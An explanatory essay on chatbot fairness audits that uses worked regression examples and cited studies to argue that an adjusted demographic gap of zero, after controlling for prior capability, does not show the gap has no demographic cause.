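# Can controlling for prior capability show that gaps between user groups in language model performance have no demographic cause?

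## The claim and the regression behind it

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to a written prompt. Researchers audit them partly to find out whether they work equally well for different people. An auditor compares performance across user groups, which are sets of users who share a demographic trait such as native language, dialect, education, race or gender. Performance means how good the output is for each user, judged against an answer key or by a person or another model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) calls unequal performance a quality-of-service harm and reports a gap between English dialects in Amazon's shopping chatbot. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports gaps by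 education and English proficiency in models of that time.

Once there is a gap, people want to know where it comes from. One way of answering, long familiar from studies of hiring and lending, is to add a control to a regression and see whether the gap survives. The argument has four steps:

1. One user group gets worse results than another.
2. The auditor adds a prior-capability score to the regression. This is any measure taken before the outcome and used as a control, such as a test of the user's skill.
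3. The coefficient on group membership falls to about zero.
4. The auditor concludes that the gap has no demographic cause.

The first three steps are measurement and arithmetic, but the fourth is a causal claim that does not follow from them. Group B may have happened to ask harder questions, in which case the auditor is right. Users in group B may write their prompts in a second language, making the prompts less clear and the answers worse. The gap then has a demographic cause that works through what the score measures. Or the score itself may be unfair to group B. All three situations can produce the same zero. Checks on the score and, above all, experiments can distinguish some of them.

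The fourth step reverses a standard test. Researchers usually control for relevant factors and often read any disparity that remains as evidence of discrimination, as Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. Here the auditor reads the absence of a remaining disparity as evidence of no discrimination. Jung and colleagues repeat an example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres that shows the danger. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. A regression of the company's decisions on race, with a control for the diploma, would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, even though the case was about the diploma rule itself.

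### Two regressions and what they compare

In a hypothetical audit, raters rate every response from 0 to 100. Responses to group A average 70 and responses to group B average 64. Every user also has a prior-capability score, measured in within-group standard deviations, and group B averages 0.6 standard deviations below group A. Within each group, users who score one standard deviation higher receive responses rated 10 points higher on average.

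The first regression has only the group in it:

quality = a + g × B + error

B is 1 for a user in group B and 0 for a user in group A, so a is group A's average, 70, and g is the raw gap, −6, which is group B's average minus group A's. This gap is not adjusted for anything else that differs between the groups.

The second regression adds the score:

quality = a′ + g′ × B + b × score + error

The coefficient b is the expected difference in response points between two users of the same group whose scores are one standard deviation apart, and it is 10. The coefficient g′, called the adjusted gap or group term, is the expected difference between a group B user and a group A user with the same score. In this audit it is 0. A group B user whose score equals the group A average can expect a response worth 70 points, the same as a group A user with that score, but group B has fewer such users.

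The raw gap equals the adjusted gap plus b times the difference in average score: −6 = 0 + 10 × (−0.6). The lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) give the same relation as the formula for omitted variable bias, the error in a "short" regression that leaves out a relevant variable. The relation holds whenever one fits both regressions to the same data by least squares, regardless of what causes what. But calling the −6 biased also assumes that the longer regression is the true model, which is most of what is in dispute.

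Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. This is not a demographic grouping, but the regressions have the same form. Without controls, the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude itself. Among conversations on the same narrowly defined task, the difference was closer to 3 points. With added controls for model, type of use and country, it rose to about 4. These estimates measure different things, so none is the single real gap. The 5-point difference measures how the two groups fare overall, and the 3-point difference measures how they fare on similar tasks. None of the three shows whether people learn to use Claude better with time or whether more skilled people signed up first, and Anthropic allows for both.

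Coefficients also vanish in practice when controls are added, and careful researchers conclude little from this. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) rated Claude prompts by the years of schooling a reader would need to understand them. Across US states, this rating was strongly associated with Claude use per head, but the association disappeared after they controlled for income per head and other features of use. They suggest that education may have been a proxy for economic development, but say they do not know whether income or education drives adoption or whether both are proxies for something else.

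An estimate of "about zero" may also be imprecise. In an exercise, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* adds race to a regression, finds a t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) below 1.96, and remarks that the variable does not bring much to the model. Such a statistic shows only that the data do not rule out zero. Suppose the group term in the invented audit were 0 with a standard error of 3 points. The usual 95% interval would run from −5.9 to +5.9, so the adjusted gap could still be nearly as large as the raw one. A large audit can narrow this interval. The rest of the argument assumes that the zero is precise, because a more interesting problem remains even then.

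### Confounders, mediators, traits and reliability

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The country in which a user grew up influences her native language and also what she asks a chatbot. She may ask about local tax rules, for example, on which the model may have very little information. An auditor who ignores country will attribute some of its effect to language. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, gives researchers the general advice to adjust for confounders, and notes that the adjustment works only if they have measured and modelled the confounder correctly.

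A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part or all of its effect. A user's native language influences how fluent her English prompts are, and the fluency of the prompt influences the answer. If the auditor compares only users with equally fluent prompts, the comparison excludes the effect that native language has through fluency. Ho advises against controlling for mediators when the aim is to find the whole effect of a cause.

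We cannot tell from the numbers alone which is which. In Ho's example, people who met the recommended level of physical activity averaged 1.7 units lower on a blood marker for diabetes, after adjustment for age, sex and education. Adjusting for obesity as well reduced the difference to 1.5. If obesity keeps people from exercising, 1.5 is the better estimate. If exercise keeps people from becoming obese, the 1.5 leaves out part of the benefit. The regression is identical in both cases, so choosing between the estimates requires knowing something about how exercise and obesity affect each other.

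The other two terms concern the score. A latent trait is the unobserved ability that a score is meant to measure. For example, an auditor cannot directly observe a user's skill at getting help from a chatbot, so the auditor infers it from ten quiz answers. Reliability is the share of a score's variance within a group that comes from the latent trait rather than random error. If a user writes two prompts in the same week and a rater gives one a high mark and the other a low mark, although her skill has not changed, the ratings have low reliability. A reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance in scores within a group is random error.

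### Three kinds of prior-capability score

"Capability" can refer to the user, the prompt or the model. Auditors should say which they mean, because group differences affect each in a different way.

**A test of the user** is the most natural reading of "prior capability". *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants went through a training phase and then did a classification task, most of them with an AI helper. The analysis considered the training score as a predictor alongside age, sex and education, and people who did better in training generally did better in the task. But a test has to be written in some language. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), a study of beginning programmers, participants raised without English understood the prompts they were shown 68% of the time, compared with 82% for those raised with English and another language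 and 88% for those raised with English alone. Capability scores from a pre-test in English would include some of that difference, so an auditor who controlled for them would be controlling partly for native language.

The test may also measure the wrong ability. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews results from Riedl and Weidmann, who found that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with an AI are statistically distinct latent traits. *ChatBench* (2025) gives similar evidence at the level of single questions. A linear model combining the accuracy of users alone and the accuracy of the model alone predicted the accuracy of users working with the model at a correlation of only 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether users first tried the question themselves. These correlations correspond to 30% to 40% of the variance.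 So two users with equal test scores may still differ considerably in how well they use a chatbot.

The auditor can rate the prompt instead of the person who wrote it. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to rate English prompts from 1 to 4 on content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. Across 34 models, one more point on a dimension was associated with 0.04 to 0.14 more points of response quality on a five-point scale. Appel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries between the schooling needed to understand the prompts and the schooling needed to understand Claude's replies.

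These ratings predict the outcome well because the model responds to the prompt. They are also the most likely of the three to be mediators, because native language, dialect and schooling all shape the prompt, which in turn shapes the response. The ratings are also rough. When Zhou and colleagues tried their rater on essays by learners of English, its average rating correlated at 0.47 with human labels of the writers' proficiency, so ratings and labels shared about 22% of their variance.

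A rating can pick up group style as well as quality. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that models respond differently to phrasing associated with women, such as hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?"). A rater who treats a hedge as a sign of a weak prompt would give women lower scores, and the regression would then attribute part of any gender gap to the score instead of the group term. Model raters may well show this kind of bias. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had a fine-tuned model mark 12,100 essays from an English test on a scale up to 5. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same proficiency band, those by speakers of European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points above those by speakers of East Asian languages. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The three bands are coarse, so the essays by speakers of European languages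 may have been better within each band, or the model may have reacted to features of the writers' first languages that the test was not meant to reward.

The third kind of score is the model's own baseline, which is its result on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in a group's language or on the tasks that a group brings. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 63 languages and found an average score of 0.42 for the languages with the least digital text and 0.70 for those with the most. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline of this kind, how well each model translates into a language, to predict how much more alike the model's answers in that language are than human answers. Translation quality predicted this far better than the language's word structure or the number of tokens (the chunks in which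 a model reads text) that the language requires.

A language baseline used as a control in an audit describes the model, not the user, and a low value may be exactly the failing that users complain of. Suppose group B writes in a language the model handles badly. A group term of zero then means that group B would be served as well as group A if the model were as good in B's language. It does not show that the model serves the two groups equally well. Also, if each group writes in one language and the baseline is one number per language, everyone in group B has the same score, and no regression can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the group. In a similar analysis by Uppadhyay and colleagues, features such as script and language family accounted for 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks, but they call the coefficients correlational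 and say that causal claims would need controlled experiments on training.

A baseline by task is easier to defend. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) describes a simulation with 2,000 spoken questions, half of them short and easy and half long and demanding. The simulation was designed so that the speaker's gender had no effect on accuracy, but the difficulty of the questions differed between male and female voices. A plain comparison of the voices can find unfairness where there is none, and controlling for the questions' content removes the error. The auditor's fourth step would be correct here.

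The baseline can still be inaccurate if the benchmark used to measure it is flawed. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines how translation errors and evaluation details skew multilingual results, starting from a task that leading models solve almost perfectly in English. In French, which has plenty of training text, GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.2% lower, and the models tended to do badly in the same languages. If a faulty translation caused such a gap, an auditor who enters the French score as the model's capability in French is adjusting for mistakes in the test.

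## Stating which demographic cause is in question

A woman who grew up speaking Hindi asks a chatbot, in English, to draft a letter to her landlord. Her neighbour, who grew up speaking English, asks for a similar letter and gets one that an auditor's rater marks higher. An auditor who says that this gap has no demographic cause could be denying any of four explanations:

1. The model reacts to a sign of the woman's group, such as her name or a remark that she comes from India.
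2. The model copes less well with the kind of English that people in her group tend to write.
3. Belonging to her group had earlier consequences that made the letter worse. She may have had less schooling in how to write such a request, or the training data may hold little about the housing problems in her community.
4. The two letters are equally good, but the rater is biased against hers.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model may perform poorly on a dialect because its training data contains little of it. How much an auditor can conclude from an adjusted gap of zero depends on which explanation the auditor wants to reject and which score the regression includes.

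### What a zero says about each explanation

Researchers can test whether a model reacts to signs of a user's group by changing the sign and keeping the question the same. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found their gaps by education and English proficiency when they put short invented user biographies before multiple-choice questions, as Haq and Saldías (2026) describe in *Dialect vs Demographics*. Haq and Saldías compared two ways of signalling a group. They asked two models to continue each of 2,219 openings from Wikipedia with one sentence. Some requests stated that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no biography but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singlish. Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals and to text less like the original Wikipedia sentence. Writing the instruction in dialect brought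 refusals close to zero and produced text slightly closer to the original than standard English did, although the text was also more negative in tone.

An adjusted gap of zero is evidence against a reaction of this kind, provided that the reaction doesn't affect the score itself. If a chatbot gave worse answers whenever a prompt included an Indian name, users with equal test scores would get unequal answers, and the group term would be negative. But the group term is an average, so opposite reactions could cancel out. For example, the results of Haq and Saldías suggest that a chatbot might refuse Black users more often when they mention their race and less often when they write in dialect.

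Whether a controlled comparison can test a group's way of writing as the cause of a gap depends on which score the auditor controls for. Zhou and colleagues had a model translate real users' Chinese prompts into English several times each, at different levels of fluency. The requests stayed roughly the same, and human raters gave a sample of 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The models mostly did not copy misspellings or grammatical mistakes into their answers, but they did reproduce weak organization and vocabulary. If an auditor controls for a rating of the prompt, the comparison excludes fluency, which is a mediator, so a gap of zero is little evidence about this explanation. A gap of zero is real evidence against it if the auditor controls instead for a test of skill that each user took in their own language. Equally skilled users would still differ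 in their English, so a model that handled one group's English badly would produce a gap between them.

A group coefficient of zero is least informative about the earlier consequences of group membership. Some of these are in the training data. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American Language in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a benchmark on which models did well on questions about everyday culture in the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. Other consequences involve the user's schooling. If poor schools lower a group's test scores, and users with low scores get worse answers, the gap will appear in the regression as an effect of the score. The group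 coefficient will then be zero because the gap arose through schooling. A zero could be evidence against schooling or training data as a cause only if the capability score were unrelated to them, which is true of few measures of capability.

The remaining possible cause is bias in the rater. A rater who marks down every response to group B creates a gap between users with equal prior-capability scores, so an adjusted gap of zero is evidence against such bias, as long as the prior-capability scores came from a different source. If one model rates both the prompts and the responses and marks down a dialect in both, the bias in the prior-capability score can hide the bias in the outcome. This is a realistic worry, since Haq and Saldías also cite a finding that reward models, which score responses during a chatbot's training, often rate African American Language lower. A rater biased in group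 B's favor can also hide a real gap. If a chatbot's answers to group B are 4 points worse than its answers to equally capable users in group A, and the rater gives group B's answers 4 points too many, the adjusted gap is zero.

Translating the answers is a more direct way to check a rater. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models gave consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, as judged by another model. To test whether the judge gave lower scores to any text in Hindi, the researchers translated some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the language the judge read did not explain the Hindi answers' lower scores.

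### Holland's argument that race is not a cause

The statistician Paul Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, objects to the whole idea of an "effect of race" in a regression. The objection starts from a common definition of a causal effect. For one user, the effect of a treatment is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is the quality of the answer she would get with the treatment and Y(0) is the quality she would get without it. Suppose the treatment is an editor who rewrites her prompt. Both quantities make sense, although in any one conversation the auditor sees only one of them. But if the "treatment" is her race, it is hard to say what the other quantity would be. Holland, who was White, thought it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

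The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument in five premises:

1. A person's race is a necessary property of that person.
2. It is therefore impossible for her to have been of another race.
3. No statement about what would have happened to her had she been of another race can then be true, except in an empty sense.
4. The effect of race on her is a difference between two such outcomes, so it is undefined.
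5. Every cause has a defined effect.

Holland distinguishes causes from attributes by whether the variable could be a treatment in an experiment, including one that ethics or practical difficulties would rule out. By this test, race is an attribute, not a cause.

The argument applies more strongly to audits that group users by race than to those that group them by schooling, and it barely applies to those that group prompts by dialect. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021) point out in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* that race is largely fixed at birth, whereas policy can improve people's education or income. The dialect of a prompt is even easier to change.

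Holland does leave race a role, which is to show for whom a treatment works. Suppose an auditor randomly chooses which prompts an editor will rewrite, and fits this regression:

quality = a + g × B + r × rewrite + d × (B × rewrite) + error

If rewriting raises the average answer by 1 point in group A and by 5 points in group B, then r is 1 and d, the interaction between group and treatment, is 4. The rewriting is the cause, and d measures how much larger its effect is for group B. Holland thinks researchers should look at interactions like this and stop interpreting the coefficient on race itself as causal.

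On Holland's view, the audit's regression can neither show nor rule out a causal effect of group. The group term compares two sets of people and does not estimate what membership did to anyone, because on this view no such quantity exists. It is therefore a mistake to read a zero group term as evidence that the effect is absent, and a critic who reads the raw gap of −6 as the effect of belonging to group B makes the same mistake.

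### Replies to Holland

Marcellesi rejects two of the premises. One is that every cause has a defined effect. Holland had said that a pupil's achievement in primary school could not be a treatment, and so could not count as a cause of her choice of secondary school. But good results do affect which schools admit her. Marcellesi seems right to conclude that Holland's framework does not cover every real cause.

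The other is that race is a necessary property. Marcellesi argues that something can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about, and adds that an experiment on race may be conceivable anyway. Researchers could use genetic engineering to randomly assign genes to embryos, then assign their upbringing by swapping the embryos between mothers. The experiment would be appalling, but that doesn't disqualify it under Holland's test. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* notes that Holland never specifies the relevant sense of "manipulable", so it is also unclear what the test excludes.

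The embryo experiment would not help an auditor much even if it were possible. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that it answers the wrong question. Someone rejected for a job wants to know whether the employer treated her differently because of her race. The experiment would instead compare her whole life with one lived as a member of another race, in which she would probably never have applied for that job.

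Marcellesi's positive argument uses an imagined case of discrimination. A society's only employer pays one racial group 30% less than another for the same jobs, although the workers are alike in every other respect that affects wages. The natural explanation is that the lower-paid group earns less because of its race and the employer's beliefs about it, and this explanation treats race as a cause. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, disagrees and thinks such claims are clearer when they name something more specific, such as an economic or social mechanism that disadvantages a racial group. Woodward still wants causal analysis, but with better-defined causes. The causes in the four explanations of the landlord letter are slightly better defined in this sense.

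Even if Marcellesi is right and race is a cause, the auditor's regression gains little, because the score may still be a mediator.

### Changing what the model can see

Another response is to study something that researchers can change. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying other people's perception of a person's race or sex instead of the person's actual race or sex. In the best-known experiment of this type, which Weinberger discusses, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with stereotypically White names and résumés with stereotypically Black names received callbacks at different rates. The names had to signal race, so the researchers tested them in a survey and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were more common among Black Americans but that respondents did not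 recognize as such. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, take a related approach, treating race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary even though nobody can vary the whole.

*Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* illustrates the ideal case with a Dr. Seuss story. Sneetches with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that the others lack, until machines arrive that can add or remove a star. It is then possible to see how the same Sneetch fares with and without one. Researchers have no such machine for studying how employers treat job applicants, but an auditor can come close with a chatbot by sending a prompt, changing the name or dialect, and sending it again in a new conversation with no memory of the first.

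Such an experiment can test whether the model reacts to a sign of the user's group, but not how belonging to that group affected the user earlier. Weinberger illustrates this with a diagram in which race affects hiring by two routes. The employer may respond to the applicant's race, and past discrimination may have kept the applicant from gaining qualifications. The present employer's perception of her race did not affect which qualifications she gained, so perceived race cannot replace race on the second route. Similarly, changing the name on a prompt does not change the schooling of the person who wrote it.

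It is also unclear what a sign of race conveys. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records as well as race. A researcher who supplies the same criminal record for every candidate removes part of what the name would normally suggest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that deciding whether to do this requires a view about what fair treatment is, and that researchers often present the decision as purely technical. The same question applies to the biographies that Haq and Saldías used, which all described a sales executive and so left the models less room to guess a user's occupation from his race. An auditor who thinks such guesses are part of the problem should leave the occupation out of the prompt.

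### Asking a descriptive question

An auditor can also give up the causal claim and ask only whether equally capable users in both groups get equally good results. Answering this requires no view on whether group membership is a cause. If the score measures capability equally well in both groups, a precise estimate of zero gap shows that these users get equally good results on average. This is useful to know because a gap of 6 points between equally capable users would be a problem for a company, and this audit shows no such gap.

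The auditor still has to decide in what respect the users should be equal. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* calls this the question of allowability and illustrates it with the control of high blood pressure. Black participants in studies are often younger than White participants, and younger adults are more likely to get their blood pressure under control. A plain comparison could therefore hide the barriers that Black participants face, and comparing people of the same age would reveal them. So adjustment can uncover a disparity as well as remove one. In a chatbot audit, most people would probably agree to compare users who ask equally difficult questions. Comparing only users who write equally fluent English is harder to justify, especially if the company sells the chatbot to people still learning the language.

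The descriptive answer does not by itself predict what would happen if the groups' scores changed. Benmarhnia and colleagues discuss a proposal by VanderWeele and Robinson to read an adjusted race coefficient as the inequality that would remain if one group had the other's distribution of some third factor, such as exposure to air pollution. In the hypothetical audit, this reading implies that raising group B's scores by 0.6 standard deviations would close the whole 6-point gap. That follows only if raising a user's score improves her answers by 10 points per standard deviation. Users with high scores may also have more time to write their prompts, and that time, rather than the score, may improve their answers. The reading therefore replaces a causal claim about race with one about the score, which needs its own evidence.

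### Adding to inequality or reflecting it

In *The Correlated Proxy Problem*, education researchers Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2025) distinguish selection processes that contribute to inequality from those that only reflect existing inequality, a distinction that fits the audit well. In their example, a boy passes a driving test and a girl fails it. His school emphasized driving lessons and hers did not. If she drives less well than he does, the test reflects the difference between the schools, but if she drives just as well and the examiner is stricter with women, the test adds inequality.

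To tell these cases apart, Souto-Maior and colleagues argue, researchers should control only for how well people meet the criteria that ought to govern selection. A control that also reflects anything else can hide the selection process's contribution. Their main case is special education in the United States, which Black students receive more often than White students. When researchers control for test scores and family background, Black students appear less likely to receive it than comparable White students. This finding has helped shift policy towards identifying more Black students with disabilities. But under federal rules, low achievement does not count as a learning disability if its cause is poor teaching or economic disadvantage. Suppose a Black student has a low score because of poor teaching and a White student has the same score because of a disability. Only the White student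 should qualify. If schools place both in special education, they wrongly place the Black student, but a comparison at equal scores will show no difference. Souto-Maior and colleagues conclude that the usual controls probably lead researchers to greatly underestimate how much the selection process adds to the over-representation of Black students.

They acknowledge that the choice of criteria is normative, and illustrate how badly it can go wrong with the segregated American South, where race itself was a criterion for entry to many programmes. A researcher who accepted that criterion and compared only people who met it would have found that selection added no racial inequality.

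The right criterion is less obvious for a chatbot than for a driving test. Licences should go to people who can drive, but there is no similar reason why good answers should go to people who write well. Many people use chatbots because they don't write well. The distinction also separates unequal schooling from thin training data, though an auditor might call both "earlier" causes. Unequal schooling happened before the user opened the chatbot, so a chatbot that gives equal answers to equal prompts may only be reflecting it. Thin training data is part of the product, so the chatbot itself contributes a low baseline in a group's language.

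A difference in averages is still not proof of bias. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body for educational testing, defends this point in *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a reply to a request that the University of California stop using admissions tests. The paper quotes the professional standards that NCME publishes with two other associations, under which group differences "should trigger heightened scrutiny" but do not in themselves show that a test is biased or unfair. NCME compares blaming a test for such differences to blaming a thermometer for global warming. The principle is sound, and it applies to both the auditor's score and the chatbot. If group B averages 0.6 standard deviations lower on a test of skill, the test may be measuring a real difference in skill. Likewise, a raw gap in the quality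 of answers does not prove that the model treats anyone unfairly.

However, NCME also attributes the differences in test scores to unequal educational opportunity. An auditor who relies on this defence of the score therefore has to accept that the gap may have a demographic cause even when the group term is zero.

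## How adding the score can bring the group term to zero

The relation between the raw gap and the adjusted gap follows from averaging the second regression over each group's users. Least squares picks coefficients that make the errors average zero within each group, so only these terms remain:

average quality in A = a′ + b × average score in A

average quality in B = a′ + g′ + b × average score in B

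Subtracting the line for A from the line for B gives

raw gap = adjusted gap + slope on the score × group difference in the score

If we write group B's shortfalls as positive numbers, the hypothetical audit gives 6 = 0 + 10 × 0.6. The general version, which the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls Cochran's formula, is derived without any assumptions about causes.

On a graph of quality against score, group A's average user is at a score of 0 and a quality of 70, and group B's is at −0.6 and 64, so the line joining them rises 10 points per standard deviation. The group term is zero because quality also rises 10 points per standard deviation within each group. If the slope within groups were 5, group B would be 3 points behind after adjustment, and if it were 15, group B would be 3 points ahead.

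When an auditor has two scores, such as a skill test and a rating of the prompt, the share of the gap that each seems to explain can depend on which is added first. Suppose group B is 0.6 standard deviations behind on both, the scores correlate at about 0.67 within groups, and each has a slope of 5 points per standard deviation in a regression that includes both. Adding either score alone cuts the gap from 6 points to 1, and adding the other removes the last point. The first score added therefore seems to explain 5 points and the second only 1. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, warns economists about this problem and divides the change using the full regression instead, which here attributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 points to each score. This division is fairer, but it doesn't show what caused the gap.

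### Four explanations for the same numbers

At least four different situations could produce the audit's results. In all of them, one standard deviation of capability corresponds to 10 points of quality, and the score contains no random error, since random error would change the slope.

One possibility is that membership of group B led to worse schooling, perhaps because the government spent less on schools that taught in group B's language. If this left group B 0.6 standard deviations less capable, the score measures that difference correctly, and less capable users get worse responses, then all 6 points are an effect of group membership, mediated by capability.

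Another possibility is that region affects capability and group membership does not. Suppose that most native speakers of group B's language grew up in a rural region where schools had few computers, and that people from that region are less capable whatever language they speak. Group B is then behind only because more of its members come from there.

The adjusted gap can also be zero when the model gives group B worse responses than equally capable users in group A. Suppose group B's true capability is only 0.2 standard deviations lower, which accounts for 2 points of the gap, and the worse responses account for another 4. The raw gap is then 6 points. If the score understates group B's capability by 0.4 standard deviations, the measured difference is 0.6 and the regression attributes all 6 points to the score. With an accurate score, the adjusted gap would have been 4 points.

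Finally, the groups may be equally capable and get equally good responses, but the same biased grader rates both the prompts and the responses. She marks group B down by 0.6 standard deviations on the score and by 6 points on the outcome.

In the table, every figure counts how far group B is behind.

| Explanation | True capability (SD) | Score (SD) | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) | Effect of group membership |
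|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse schooling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 6 − 10 × 0.6 = 0 | 6 points, through capability |
| Region | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 6 − 10 × 0.6 = 0 | None |
| Hidden penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 10 × 0.2 + 4 = 6 | 6 − 10 × 0.6 = 0 | At least the 4-point penalty |
| Biased grader | 0 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 − 10 × 0.6 = 0 | 6 points in the ratings, none in the responses |

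The spread of scores and ratings within each group could also be the same in all four data sets, so the data sets could be identical for every user. No further analysis of these three variables could then tell the explanations apart.

*A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* calls the raw gap the total effect, the adjusted gap the direct effect, and the slope times the difference the indirect effect. These causal names for the terms of the identity suit the schooling explanation but are wrong for the other three. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) gives the general rule behind the example of exercise and obesity, which is that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators,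 or competing predictors*, extend this to variables that merely go together, for which the correlations and the statistical test can also be the same. Ho adds that an estimate may shrink after adjustment even if the added variable has no causal role.

An auditor with information from outside the regression, such as where users grew up, could compare the two groups within each region, without using the score. The gap would disappear in this comparison if region explained it, but would remain if it came from worse schooling for group B in every region.

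An auditor who built the data can know why an adjustment removes a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five language models job applications, credit files and medical cases under names that signal race and gender. In one part of the study, when they reworded the instructions, the raw gap was −0.32 against Black names. It shrank to −0.01 once they compared the names on the same applications, because the Black names had happened to be on weaker ones. They could safely attribute the gap to the applications because they had assigned the names themselves. An auditor of real users rarely knows this much about how the groups came to have different scores.

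The hidden penalty and the biased grader both require a coincidence, because the penalty has to equal exactly 10 times the error in the score. An exact zero is therefore somewhat less surprising if schooling or region explains the gap. But the penalty and the error may have a common source, as they do with the biased grader, or when a dialect lowers both the test score and the quality of the response. *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) shows that biases can also offset each other in a simple linear model with one measured and one unmeasured confounder, so adjusting for the measured one does not necessarily reduce the bias. The match also doesn't have to be exact, because real audits cannot measure a gap exactly.

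### Why "not significant" is not "zero"

Suppose the audit has 200 users per group, and that ratings vary around the regression line with a standard deviation of 15 points. If group and score were unrelated, the standard error of the group term would be

15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 points

Group membership and the score are related, which makes it slightly harder to separate their contributions. The usual correction is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), where r² is the share of the score's variance explained by group membership. Each group's average is 0.3 standard deviations from the overall average, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 to a within-group variance of 1. So r² is 0.09/1.09 and the factor is 1.09. The standard error rises only to 1.57, and the 95% interval extends about 3 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero is compatible with a gap half as large as the raw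 one.

The audit also has low statistical power, meaning it would often miss a gap that exists. If group B were really 3 points behind after adjustment, the group term would be statistically significant only about 48% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 430 users per group. The penalty can therefore stay hidden even if the error in the score doesn't cancel it exactly. If the score understated group B's capability by between 0.1 and 0.7 standard deviations, the adjusted gap would be less than 3 points, and this audit would miss it more often than not.

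In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a nonsignificant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly discuss the possibility that an effect exists but the study could not detect it.

An equivalence test is better suited to the auditor's claim. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that no standard test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. The researcher first sets bounds, such as 2 points either way. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap of 2 points or more against group B, and another checks the same for a gap in its favour. If both gaps are ruled out at the 5% level, the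 groups count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

The hypothetical audit could not have passed this test, even with its estimate of exactly zero, because its 90% interval extends 2.6 points either side of zero, beyond the bounds of 2. It would need about 1,050 users per group to have an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides tools for doing this calculation in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to published claims that compressing a model leaves its accuracy intact. Its label for a study with too few test items to support its claim is "underpowered for its own assertion", which criticises the evidence without calling the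 claim false. Many audits that report a vanished demographic gap may well deserve this label too.

The bounds must be justified, because wide enough bounds will make almost any two groups count as equivalent. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of result would change a decision. For a chatbot, this might be the smallest difference in quality that users notice. Setting the bounds in points of quality is simplest, since *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that researchers cannot just state them in standardized units and run the usual test.

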